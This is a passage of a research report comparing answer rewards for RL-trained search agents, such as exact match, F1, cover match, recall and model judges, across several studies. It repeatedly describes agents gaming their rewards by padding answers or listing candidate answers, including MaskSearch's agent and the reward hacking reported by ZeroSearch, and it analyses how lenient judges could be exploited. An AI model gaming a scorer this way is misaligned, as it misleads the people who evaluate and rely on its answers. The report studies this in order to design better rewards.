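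On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent trained on exact match seems to have failed at finding the facts rather than at wording its answers. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. If that were the main problem here, many of the answers that failed exact match would have passed cover match and earned partial credit under F1. But the agent scored 29.0 by exact match, 29.0 by cover match and 30.0 by F1, so its wrong answers were usually completely wrong. Its cover-match score was even below the 33.6 of an untrained Llama model of similar size that received search results once. The scores don't explain why the agent failed to find the facts.

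The rewards also had different ranges, which complicates the comparison. Song and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one under both exact match and cover match, while F1 ran from 0 to 1. The penalty for a bad format was 2 points in every case, so getting the answer right counted for up to twice as much, relative to the format, under exact match as under F1. This difference alone can't explain exact match's poor result, though, since cover match used the same range and did almost as well as F1.

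Responses were longest under F1, shorter under cover match, and shortest under exact match. These lengths are for the whole response, so they don't show whether F1 lengthened the final answers. Song and colleagues say the agent trained on cover match often wrote long responses with irrelevant information around the correct answer, but they don't say this about the agent trained on F1.

### Nine runs with a small model

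In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, under each of three rewards: exact match, plain F1, and F1 with the 0.1 floor for well-formatted answers that Chen and colleagues used in ReSearch. They used GRPO with groups of five and trained on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four linked facts to answer. They repeated the training for each reward with three random seeds, which changed the order of the training questions and the sampling of the rollouts.

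Each agent answered 51,713 questions from seven question sets. The untrained model had an average exact-match score of 0.092. The table shows each run's best score up to step 180, the last step that all nine runs completed.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with 0.1 floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

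The runs trained with exact match came last with every seed, even though the table measures exact match. If the reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance (0.037) of coming last all three times, and the chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 0.111. Jayadas and colleagues report both figures because they had chosen exact match as the baseline before seeing any results but had not registered a prediction that it would come last.

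Longer training weakens the result. The seed-44 run with exact match continued to step 310 and recovered from 0.249 to 0.318. That is above the 0.309 of F1 with the floor but below the 0.352 of plain F1, the best score in the study. The model may simply learn more slowly with exact match. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) using the same questions they report scores on, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unevenly. They consider only the seed-44 gap of 6.9 points between plain F1 and exact match clearly larger than this inflation.

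The agents trained on exact match scored lower mostly because they failed to finish more often. On the four test sets that require several facts, 22.8% of their attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% under plain F1 and 5.0% under F1 with the floor. Among completed attempts with two searches, the number at which all the agents did best, the exact-match score was 0.386 after exact-match training and 0.378 after F1 training. This comparison may favor exact-match training, because the attempts its agents failed to finish could have been on harder questions.

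Before training, more than 70% of attempts produced no valid answer, mostly because they hit the 8,192-token limit. With seed 44, this share fell to 1% under both F1 rewards by step 310 but only to 37% under exact match. Exact match therefore left more attempts without a valid answer in this study, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found.

Jayadas and colleagues think the cause is that GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. At the start of training, fewer than 5% of rollouts were exact matches. At that rate, at least 78% of groups of five contain no exact match, so the agent learns nothing from them (own calculation). The rate peaked at about 20 to 22%, which would still leave at least 29% of groups without an exact match. F1 can produce different scores in some of these groups because one answer may share a word with the reference. An unfinished attempt then scores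 below a partly correct one, so the agent is rewarded for finishing. The researchers didn't record how much scores varied within groups, so this remains a hypothesis. A larger group might solve the same problem without partial credit.

Like F1+, the 0.1 floor scores a wrong answer 0.1 higher than a missing one. The 7B agent's exact-match score was 0.038 higher with the F1+ penalties than with plain F1. The floor raised the small model's score by 0.009 with two of the seeds and lowered it by 0.010 with the third. A small incentive to answer seems to help most when the agent would otherwise stop answering, although F1+ also penalized skipping the search.

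### F1 in an agent that runs parallel searches

In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B agent that sends three queries at once and then summarizes the useful results. The answer reward was F1. The agent could earn two further rewards of 0.1, one for issuing enough queries and one for including the reference answer in a summary. When they replaced F1 with exact match, the average exact-match score fell from 0.416 to 0.403. The score fell on all seven test sets, by between 0.005 (TriviaQA) and 0.030 (Bamboogle). Liu, Mao and colleagues say they averaged their results over three runs, but they don't report the variation.

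Switching from F1 to exact match also affected the two extra rewards, which the agent got only if its answer scored above zero. One word in common with the reference was enough to earn them under F1, while exact match required the whole answer to be right. The condition itself affected performance, since the average fell to 0.364 when Liu and colleagues gave the extra rewards regardless of the answer. The drop to 0.403 therefore reflects both the loss of partial credit and a stricter condition for the extra rewards.

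Liu and colleagues' F1 version gives the agent another reason to pad or hedge, since adding a word that might be in the reference could qualify the agent for the other two rewards as well as earn partial credit. They report no answer lengths, so there is no direct measure of whether the agent responded to this incentive.

### Why the studies disagree

The table below gives each study's average exact-match scores. The test sets differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The averages for Song and colleagues were calculated for this report from their three test sets.

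| Study | Model size | Exact-match reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7B | 0.422 | 0.391 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B | 0.297 | 0.288 |
| Song and colleagues | 7B | 0.363 | 0.530 |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | 0.271 | 0.305 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3B | 0.403 | 0.416 |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the two 7B comparisons had opposite results. A more promising explanation is how often the agents could find an exact match at the start of training. Song and colleagues used only questions that a related 7B model had needed at least ten attempts to answer correctly, and Jayadas and colleagues started with a small model that rarely got an exact match. In both studies, an agent trained on exact match would often have received no positive reward for any of its attempts, so partial credit could help more. Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues didn't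 select for difficulty in this way and trained on NQ and HotpotQA, where exact matches were probably more common. F1 gained only 0.013 in the parallel-search agent and did worse than exact match in both agents trained by Xu and colleagues. None of the studies varied question difficulty while comparing rewards, so this explanation is untested.

The instability that Xu and colleagues saw under F1 is harder to explain. Jayadas and colleagues point out that their plain F1 reward had no protection against missing answers either, yet their agents kept answering. They conclude that neither model size nor the lack of this protection predicts the collapse, and they leave its cause open. The two studies also differ in algorithm, prompt, training questions and token limit, any of which could matter.

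*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a reward for correctness alone as prone to collapse because it is nearly binary, and lists F1 among the fixes. This is almost the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. The advice fits the results of Jayadas and colleagues, where F1 gave the agents feedback on attempts that exact match scored as equal failures, but it doesn't explain the PPO runs in which F1 was the less stable reward.

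The choice of checkpoint can also hide or expose a collapse. With seed 43, the test scores of the F1-trained agent in the study by Jayadas and colleagues fell far between steps 130 and 190, then recovered. Because the study reports each run's best checkpoint, the fall hardly affects the results. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which trains search agents with GRPO and F1, counts a run as collapsed if its reward, after reaching 98% of its peak, stays below 80% of the peak for five steps in a row. It then reports scores from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse. These scores measure how good an agent can get, while scores from the end of training also reflect the risk of collapse.

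When training goes well under both rewards, the differences are small. On HotpotQA, where Song and colleagues' exact-match agent worked normally, F1 training raised the exact-match score by 3 points. In the parallel-search agent, the gain was 1.3 points, part of which may come from the looser condition on the extra rewards.

### Signs of longer answers in the test scores

Three of the four studies don't report answer length, but their test scores provide an indirect measure of it. An answer that passes cover match but fails exact match contains the reference plus extra text. Subtracting the exact-match score from the cover-match score gives the percentage of such answers. The table shows this difference for HotpotQA in the study by Song and colleagues and for all seven test sets in the study by Jayadas and colleagues (own calculations).

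| Study | Training reward | Exact match (%) | Cover match (%) | Right text plus extra text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Exact match | 55.0 | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| Song and colleagues | F1 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 7.4 |
| Song and colleagues | Cover match | 53.4 | 65.0 | 11.6 |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Exact match | 27.1 | 30.0 | 2.9 |
| Jayadas and colleagues | F1 with 0.1 floor | 30.7 | 35.3 | 4.6 |
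| Jayadas and colleagues | F1 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 6.5 |

For the 7B agent on HotpotQA, the share of answers with extra text was almost the same under F1 and exact match, and clearly larger under cover match. For the 0.8B agent, the share under plain F1 was more than twice that under exact match. Across seeds, the share at each run's best checkpoint ranged from 2.2% to 3.3% under exact match and from 4.5% to 8.1% under plain F1. An uncertain agent has more to gain from extra words, which may be why the effect appears in the weaker model, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that.

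The parallel-search study allows only a looser comparison, between its own F1-trained agent and a version of Search-R1 trained on exact match, both using a 3B model. Extra text appeared in 3.5% of the F1-trained agent's answers and 2.6% of Search-R1's. The F1-trained agent's answers also contained the reference answer more often, and among the answers that contained it, 7.7% had extra text for both agents (own calculations).

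This measure misses any hedge that leaves out the reference, and it can count accidental matches, such as the letters "no" inside "Norway". It also can't separate padding from hedging. If the reference is "Springfield", the answers "Springfield, Illinois" and "Springfield or Chicago" both count as the right text with something added. None of the four studies reports how many answers of each kind its agents gave.

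## Recall rewards, length caps and what agents did under them

Several developers have seen search agents pad their answers or list candidate answers during training, but none of those agents was training on F1 at the time. The reward was either word recall or a check that apparently amounted to cover match, and neither penalizes wrong words. In one case, the developers adopted F1 to stop the padding.

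### Three rewards in MaskSearch

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, compared three rewards. Their agents first practice on Wikipedia paragraphs with one to four names, dates or other key terms blanked out, using a search engine to fill the gaps. They then train on HotpotQA questions. For reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by the group's standard deviation, with 16 rollouts per question. Half of the reward was for following the format and half was for the answer. They tried three rules for the answer half:

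- **Recall:** the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.
- **Penalized recall:** the same share, minus a penalty for long answers.
- **Model judge:** 1 if Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger language model, considers the answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

If A is the length of the answer and R the length of the reference, penalized recall is:

Reward = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log2(A / 8R), 0), 4)

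The penalty is zero until the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. After that, every doubling of the length adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. The table shows scores for answers of different lengths that all contain the reference "Mary Shelley" (own calculations, answer half only).

| Words in the answer | Recall | Penalized recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
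| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A 256-word answer scores the same as the bare name under plain recall. It still scores 0.20 under penalized recall, more than a short wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues ran the comparison with a 7B Qwen model and tracked its scores on a development set. Under plain recall, the agent added a lot of irrelevant information to its answers and its responses became much longer, even though the prompt asked for a brief answer, as in Search-R1. The length penalty shortened the answers substantially, but the agent then listed candidate answers within the limit.

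This is direct evidence that a search agent can learn both padding and hedging from its reward. It doesn't show how common either was, because Wu and colleagues don't count padded answers or lists, and they plot the lengths of whole responses rather than answers alone.

The agent trained with the judge scored 34.71 points higher than one of the other two agents and 19.48 points higher than the other. Wu and colleagues don't state which gap belongs to which reward, but they report that the agent trained on plain recall did worst when a judge scored the answers, so the larger gap should be for plain recall. If so, the penalty closed 15.23 of the 34.71 points, a little under half.

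A Qwen 72B model also did the scoring, which gave the judge-trained agent an advantage because it was tested on much the same thing it had trained for. Under its instructions, the judge should accept extra words, and even expressions of doubt, if the answer contains the reference and nothing that contradicts it. In one example, an answer names Barack Obama's two daughters but adds that this needs confirming, and it counts as correct. Another answer names both daughters along with "Susan" and "Einstein", and it counts as incorrect. The judge is therefore supposed to accept padding but reject hedging between several answers, a distinction that word overlap can't make.

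If the judge followed these instructions, harmless padding can't explain a gap of 34.71 points. The irrelevant text may have included competing answers, or the agent may have found the right fact less often. The judge may also have made more mistakes on long answers. Wu and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

They trained their main agents with the judge reward but tested them by word recall, the measure that had led to padding when it was used in training. Their best 7B agent averaged 71.01 on six test sets. An agent trained with this judge has little reason to pad, but a recall score wouldn't show whether it had.

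### Why the agent could still list candidates

For a two-word reference, penalized recall allows 16 words without penalty, enough for eight two-word names separated by commas. Each of the eight raises the expected reward if it has any chance of being right. A ninth name adds a penalty of 0.034, so it raises the expected reward if its probability of being right is above 3.4%. Under F1, if the first eight names had a combined probability of 80%, the ninth would need a probability above 8.9% (own calculations).

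Comparing rollouts with each other doesn't discourage lists either. Under recall, a single correct name and an eight-name list that includes it both score 1, so training doesn't favor the single name. Under F1, the list would score 0.22 and the single name would still score 1.

The penalty reduces a long answer's advantage only when the other scores in its group aren't all zero, so it may not reduce that advantage on hard questions. Suppose one rollout writes a 256-word list that includes the reference, while the other 15 give short answers that share no words with it. The list scores 0.20 and the others score 0. If all 16 answers are correctly formatted, dividing by the standard deviation gives the list the same advantage that a lone correct answer would get for scoring 1.

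The limit may have been even looser than these examples suggest. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the comparison used HotpotQA questions or paragraphs with blanks. In their example of the paragraph task, the agent has to return the whole paragraph, which is 39 words long with the blanks filled in. If the reference was that long, the penalty would have started only above 312 words.

### ZeroSearch's switch to F1

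*ZeroSearch* comes from the same Alibaba lab as MaskSearch and shares several authors with it. It trains agents with a language model that imitates a search engine, which avoids the cost of real searches. Its developers switched to F1 because answers had grown too long under what they called exact match, although strict exact match does not reward extra words.

*ZeroSearch* defines exact match in the usual strict way for its final tests, but it gives no definition for the preliminary runs, which may have used a containment check such as cover match. The appendices list the learning rates, number of rollouts and simulated search engine settings, but not the scoring rule for the preliminary runs.

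The developers describe reward hacking, which means that the longer answers must have earned some reward. Length could also have drifted upward by chance if nearly every rollout scored 0, because the reward would then do little to control length in either direction, but that would not be reward hacking.

The main experiments can't show how well the switch to F1 worked, because the developers used F1 for every agent they trained by reinforcement learning, including their own version of Search-R1, to make the comparison fair. They also report no answer lengths from before or after the change. In two printed examples, a trained agent's final answers ("London, England" and "Katharine Ross") are identical to the references, but these examples were selected and are weak evidence.

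F1 removes most of the reward for a long answer. A ten-word answer that contains a two-word reference scores 1 under cover match but 0.33 under F1. F1 was a sensible remedy for developers whose agents were padding answers under a containment check like cover match, though it still leaves a smaller incentive to hedge.

The experiments were also too short to rule out the answer avoidance that Xu and colleagues saw with F1. The typical run described in the *ZeroSearch* appendices lasted 200 steps, and Xu and colleagues' agents were stable for their first 250.

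### Cover match with a ten-word limit

Song and colleagues switched from F1 back to cover match, even though they had seen long responses under cover match. The format rules for R1-Searcher already allowed only a "final short answer" between the answer tags, but they didn't define "short".

Two months later, Song and colleagues introduced R1-Searcher++, which does specify a word limit. An answer earns 1 if it contains the reference and has no more than ten words, and 0 otherwise. They added the limit because they had seen agents write longer answers to make a match more likely.

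They used cover match again because they considered exact match too strict and because they needed a yes-or-no verdict for another part of the reward, a bonus for the correct rollout that used the fewest searches. Their description of the reward doesn't include answer lengths with and without the limit, so it doesn't show how much the limit helped.

The ten-word limit leaves room for padding. If the expected answer is "Mary Shelley", the six-word answer "Mary Shelley wrote the novel Frankenstein" gets full credit, compared with 0.57 under F1, which is arguably the better score because the answer is right. But an agent can also hedge within ten words by listing five two-word names separated by commas. It can fit four names if it puts "or" before the last one, or three if it puts "or" between all of them. If the question asks for a year, it can list ten different years.

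Suppose an agent finds ten equally likely candidates, each a two-word name that shares no words with the others. Answering with one name has an expected reward of 0.10 under every rule below. The table shows the highest expected reward the agent can get if it may list any number of names, separated by commas (own calculations).

| Reward | Best number of names | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0.10 |
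| F1 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Cover match with a ten-word limit | 5 | 0.50 |
| Penalized recall, as in MaskSearch | 10 | 0.94 |
| Cover match or recall without a limit | 10 | 1.00 |

The ten-word limit halves the highest expected reward under cover match, but an agent that uses all ten words still gets five times as much as one that gives a single name. F1 has no limit on the number of names, but listing all of them less than doubles the reward.

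The difference is clearer when the agent has a strong favorite. F1 then favors giving only that name, while cover match with a length cap still favors adding any others that fit, even a name with a 1% chance of being correct. The cap therefore limits the list's length but gives the agent no reason to leave out a name that fits.

To keep out two two-word names, the cap would have to be tightened to three words, but then no answer could earn the reward if the reference had four. Under the ten-word cap, even a perfect answer already scores 0 if the reference is longer than ten words.

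A limit could instead depend on the length of the reference, as in MaskSearch. A limit below twice the reference length would exclude a list of two equally long names. But for a one-word reference, it would allow only one word, making the rule as strict as exact match.

The search bonus in R1-Searcher++ may add to the incentive to list several answers. An agent can name candidates from memory, and if one is right, the rollout counts as correct with zero searches. The bonus is twice the variance in the number of searches, up to a ceiling. If every rollout in a group is correct, and half search twice while the other half don't search, the variance is 1. The rollouts without a search then qualify for a bonus of 2 before the ceiling, compared with 1 for being correct. A list from memory could therefore earn more than a single name that the agent had checked.

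Song and colleagues report that R1-Searcher++ made 42.9% fewer searches than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The bonus was meant to reduce searching, so the drop is not evidence that lists were responsible. They evaluated the finished agent with F1 and a model judge, and frequent long lists would have shown up to some extent in the F1 score.

### Length penalties on F1

No published search agent appears to combine F1 with a numerical length cap or an explicit length penalty, so there is no ablation of one. The closest example is an emotion-recognition model called HyDRA, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, trained to describe short video clips with a set of emotion labels. They multiplied the F1 score by a length factor:

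Length factor = number of true labels / number of predicted labels

If a clip has four true labels and the model predicts eight, its F1 score is halved. This penalty was meant to stop the model from adding labels just to catch more of the true ones. After training, most of its predictions had two labels, while the true sets typically had five to eight. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty worked.

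The length factor may have overcorrected. As printed, the formula doesn't cap the factor at 1, so it raises the score of a set that is too small. With six true labels, a complete and correct set scores 1, but a single correct label has an F1 of 0.29 and a length factor of 6, for a product of 1.71 (own calculation, treating each label separately). Liu and colleagues say they scaled each part of the reward to between 0 and 1, but they don't explain how. They also note that their F1 score merges related emotions, so two labels can cover more than two of the true labels.

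They didn't train a version with F1 and no length factor. The nearest test removed the whole accuracy reward, including F1, and the average score on detailed emotion labels fell from 43.00 to 38.40. This shows the accuracy reward was useful, but not whether the length factor was.

The same idea can be applied to question answering by multiplying F1 by the number of words in the reference divided by the number in the answer, with this factor capped at 1 so that incomplete answers get no bonus. A list of two names, one of them correct, then scores 0.33 instead of 0.67 if the names are equally long and share no words. Adding the second name would raise the expected score only if that name were more than twice as likely as the first, which is impossible when the first is the most likely. Longer lists of this kind do even worse (own calculation).

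Padded answers would also score lower. The score for "Mary Shelley wrote the novel Frankenstein" would drop from 0.57 to 0.23, although the answer is correct.

Under GRPO, the penalty would also fail when every other rollout scores 0, like the one in MaskSearch. A list that includes the reference then gets the same advantage however large the penalty is, unless the rule gives it no credit.

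## Checking F1 scores against a model judge

A model judge can give no credit to a list of candidate answers, even if the list shares many words with the reference. Researchers have used judges to find answers with misleading F1 scores and to replace F1 as the training reward.

### Answers that F1 overpays or underpays

Wan and colleagues scored 1,176 answers with both F1 and Gemini Flash, a Google language model, and grouped the disagreements by pattern. The table shows some examples from the February 2026 revision of their paper.

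| Question | Reference | Agent's answer | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A composer's date of birth | 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | Wrong |
| The illustrator of an Oz book | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 | Wrong |
| A group in a physics problem | 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers mod 2) | 1.00 | Wrong |
| An island's population | 56000 | 56,000 | 0 | Right |
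| The length of a river | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0 | Right |
| The number of a stanza | 2 | Second | 0 | Right |
| The side Ares fought on | the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 | Right |

A birth date with the wrong day or year gets the same F1 score as a list of two unrelated names, one of which is correct.

Some of these errors come from the code or the references, not from F1 itself. Wan and colleagues say they remove punctuation before comparing, but the SQuAD script does that too and would give "56,000" full marks. Their scores would make sense if their code instead replaced each punctuation mark with a space. "56,000" would then become "56" and "000", neither of which matches, and the typesetting codes for 2ℤ and ℤ₂ would break up into the same three words. If so, a slash separates two candidates as well as a comma does, and "Paris/Lyon" scores 0.67 instead of the 0 that the SQuAD script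 gives. Other references are faulty, such as "eddieredmayne" for Eddie Redmayne and "akele" for Akela.

The answers that F1 scored too low also show how it can reward padding when the reference's wording is unpredictable. If an agent can't predict whether the reference will be "2" or "second", it can write "2, second" and score 0.67 either way, compared with an average of 0.5 for one form when both are equally likely (own calculation). Both forms name the same stanza, so this is padding rather than hedging. If a judge accepts either form, the agent has no reason to give both.

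None of the 18 examples that Wan and colleagues print is a list of competing candidates. A list containing the right name could have been among the answers that F1 scored too high, since F1 would give it partial credit and a strict judge would reject it. But Wan and colleagues don't count the answers in each pattern or say that the patterns cover every disagreement. A list without the right name would usually score 0 under both measures, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

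They also don't name the agent that wrote the answers. There are as many answers as questions in their test set, which suggests that a single agent answered each question once. If that was their first agent, which was trained with F1, the missing lists are weak evidence that it seldom hedged. The missing lists aren't evidence about the effects of F1 training if the answers came from one of the later agents, which were trained with a judge.

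### Replacing F1 with a judge during training

In the same paper, Wan and colleagues tested F1 as a reward more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on three question sets, using either F1 or verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the reward and keeping everything else the same. They ran the comparison three times and used the stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge the agents' test answers.

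The judge-trained agent did much better, but the paper shows the difference only as curves and gives no number in the text. The F1-trained agent averaged 61.4% across ten test sets. The final agent reached 71.1% after switching to the judge and making three further changes, to the training algorithm, the training data and the handling of errors at test time. Wan and colleagues credit all four changes with substantial gains, so the judge should account for only part of the 9.7-point difference.

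Part of that share may reflect the choice of test. Both judges are Gemini models, so the judge-trained agent was trained on a reward similar to the test, as MaskSearch's judge-trained agent was. The two judges agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers (97.62%). Wan and colleagues read the other 28 and concluded that the cheaper judge was wrong in 15 (11 times too strict, 4 times too lenient) and the stronger one was wrong in 13, always too strict.

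This is good evidence that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one. Wan and colleagues also tried GPT-5-Nano, which costs even less, and saw no clear difference in the trained agents. But measuring agreement doesn't reveal mistakes that the judges share, such as both accepting "Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley". Wan and colleagues checked 100 random verdicts by hand and report strong agreement, but they don't give a number or say whether any of those answers contained two candidates.

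The training result therefore shows that F1 was a poorer signal than the judge, but not which of its faults mattered. The F1-trained agent may have done worse because F1 gave no credit for correct rewordings, because it gave credit for near misses, or because it encouraged lists that the test judge rejected. Answer lengths would have helped narrow this down, but Wan and colleagues don't report them.

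If the judge rejected every hedge, their scores limit how often one F1-trained agent could have hedged. The agent passed the judge on 92.0% of questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 88.3% from NQ and 82.7% from TriviaQA, the three datasets it had trained on, so hedges made up at most 8.0%, 11.7% and 17.3% of its attempts (own calculations). Hedging in 18% of answers would have explained the whole difference in answer length that Xu and colleagues found, so an agent like this one probably hedged less often than that.

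The limit applies only to fairly easy questions. Before testing, Wan and colleagues used another Gemini model to remove ambiguous and badly written questions, which an agent might well give two answers to, from seven of the ten sets. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard web searches, the F1-trained agent got only 1.9% right, so the other 98.1% of its answers could include almost any amount of hedging.

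### F1 and judge scores for DeepResearcher

Zheng and colleagues tested the F1-trained DeepResearcher on 512 questions from each test set except Bamboogle, which has only 125. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows DeepResearcher's F1 and judge scores and the gap between them. It also shows the gap for the base-model version of Search-R1, which was trained with exact match, and for Search-o1, which was prompted to search the web and had no reinforcement learning. The gaps and averages were calculated for this report.

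| Test set | DeepResearcher, F1 | DeepResearcher, judge | Gap | Search-R1 gap | Search-o1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 39.6 | 61.9 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 22.7 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4 | 85.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| HotpotQA | 52.8 | 64.3 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.7 | 66.6 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 29.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0 | 72.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| PopQA | 48.5 | 52.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
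| Average | 53.9 | 61.8 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

The gap between the judge's score and the F1 score mixes opposite effects, so it can't be read as a measure of padding or hedging. Each answer the judge accepts adds 1 minus its F1 score to the gap, and each answer it rejects subtracts the F1 score. A correct rewording with no matching words adds a full point, while a near-miss date subtracts 0.67. A two-name list adds 0.33 if the judge accepts it and subtracts 0.67 if the judge rejects it.

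In a hypothetical example, two agents each answer 100 questions. The first gives 60 answers that match the reference exactly, 10 correct rewordings that share no words with it, and 30 completely wrong names. The second gives 40 exact answers, 30 comma-separated pairs that include the right name, and 30 completely wrong names. If the judge accepts the pairs, both agents score 60 by F1 and 70 by the judge, even though only the second hedges. If the judge rejects the pairs, the second agent still scores 60 by F1 but only 40 by the judge (own calculations). Hedging therefore reduces the gap between the judge score and the F1 score when the judge is strict, and can make it negative.

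In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a model that answered from memory without searching did show a negative gap. It scored 17.0 by F1 and 15.0 by the judge on PopQA, and 8.5 and 7.4 on MuSiQue. The partial credit its wrong answers received under F1 must have exceeded the credit its right answers lost. Wrong names that share a word with the reference could cause this, as could answers that list several candidates.

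DeepResearcher's gap is wider than Search-R1's on all seven sets, which fits the slightly longer answers that Xu and colleagues measured under F1. But DeepResearcher also searched the open web, while Search-R1 searched a copy of Wikipedia, where many of the reference answers come from, so Search-R1's wording was more likely to match. Search-o1 had the widest average gap of the three, even though it had no F1 training. The test set also matters a lot, since all three agents have their largest gap on NQ. These comparisons are too confounded to show that the reward affected the answers.

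Judge scores also don't carry over well from one paper to another. When Wan and colleagues tested DeepResearcher with their own judge, search tools and cleaned-up questions, it scored 89.6 on NQ and 62.8 on MuSiQue, compared with 61.9 and 29.3 in its developers' tests. Those differences are larger than any gap in the table.

Zheng and colleagues don't report answer lengths, and they print only four worked examples, chosen to show the agent planning, cross-checking, reflecting and admitting failure. They prompted the agent to put only the final answer between the answer tags, without explanations. By Wan and colleagues' count, DeepResearcher trained for only 34 steps, compared with 320 for their own F1-trained agent, so it had little time to learn to list several answers.

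*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) compares the two measures more loosely. Claude 3 Haiku rated answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and the four models' averages fell between 3.22 and 3.39. Their order did not differ systematically from the F1 ranking. This supports using F1 to rank those models, but the ranking would be the same if they all hedged equally often.

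F1 and judge scores can diverge when answers are longer. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested versions of an agent with different parts of the reward removed. On one dataset, one version scored 11.2 on F1 and 60.7 with the judge, while another scored 30.4 and 64.6. The second version had nearly three times the word overlap, but its judge score was only 3.9 points higher.

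### Whether a judge would accept a list

Whether a judge discourages hedging depends on its instructions and on how well it follows them. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini that an answer need not match a reference word for word but must mean the same as at least one reference. A strict reading rules out "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley", which doesn't mean the same as "Mary Shelley". But the prompt doesn't mention extra candidates, and a lenient judge could accept the answer because it contains the right name.

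Wan and colleagues print a much more detailed prompt. Under its rules, the judge should ignore extra text that doesn't contradict the reference, which permits harmless padding, but mark as incorrect any expression of uncertainty such as "maybe" and any added claim that conflicts with the reference. These rules should catch most hedges, but they are weakest against a bare list with commas, the form that F1 rewards most, because it contains no word that signals doubt. Another rule adds to the risk by making a match with any one correct reference enough when the question asks for a single item. This rule seems meant for questions with several acceptable references, but a judge could misread it as permission to accept a list with one correct name.

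*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) includes a stricter judge prompt. The judge must first extract one exact final answer from the response, or write "None" if there isn't one. It then marks the answer wrong if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity. A list of candidate answers should fail at one of these steps. However, the judge can see the reference answer while it extracts, so it might pick the matching name out of the list and then approve it. Extracting the answer in a separate call, without the reference, would prevent this.

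Even an imperfect judge can remove the incentive to hedge. Suppose it accepts every correct single name, and accepts a two-name list containing the right name with probability a. If the two candidates have probabilities p1 and p2 of being right, the list scores a × (p1 + p2) on average, and the first candidate alone scores p1. The second candidate is never more likely than the first, so the list can't score more on average if a is one half or less. For a list of k names, the limit is 1/k, so a judge could accept up to 10% of ten-name lists containing the right name without making hedging worthwhile. F1 gives a two-name list containing the right name 0.67, the same average score as a judge that accepts two thirds of such lists (own calculations).

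These limits have to hold for each way of writing a list. If a judge rejects nearly all lists joined by "or" but accepts most lists with commas, its overall acceptance rate may look safe while training teaches the agent to use commas. A judge that accepts every list would be worse than F1, because it would reward lists as cover match does.

Before training, developers could measure how often the judge accepts hedged answers. They could take a few hundred correct answers, add a plausible wrong candidate to each with a comma, a slash or "or", and count how many the judge accepts. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report such a test.

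A strict judge doesn't prevent an agent from spreading its guesses over several attempts if the test counts only the best one. *SearchGym* (2026) trains with token-level F1 and tests with a Qwen model as judge. On its hardest test sets, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. Under that rule, an agent with four plausible candidates has the best chance of success if it gives a different one each time, which is much like listing all four under cover match.

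### Labeling the answers

We still need a count of how often agents pad or hedge their answers after training with each reward. To get one, researchers would train the same model with F1 and with exact match, using several random seeds, and sample final answers from the same training steps. They would leave out questions that ask for a list. People who don't know which reward produced an answer would label it as single, padded, hedged or missing. They would also label the untrained model's answers, to show whether F1 adds hedges or exact match removes them.

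With 400 labeled answers per agent, a hedging rate of 18% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether hedging could account for the whole difference in length that Xu and colleagues found. If 300 answers contained no hedges, the true rate would very likely be below 1%. These figures are this report's own calculations, which treat the answers as independent and ignore variation between training runs.

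The sample should include enough hard questions, where GRPO favors lists most. The check should also record how each answer joins its candidates. If the F1 reward is causing the agent to hedge, lists should become more common during training, especially on hard questions, and commas should gradually replace "or".

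## Precision weighting and exact-match gates

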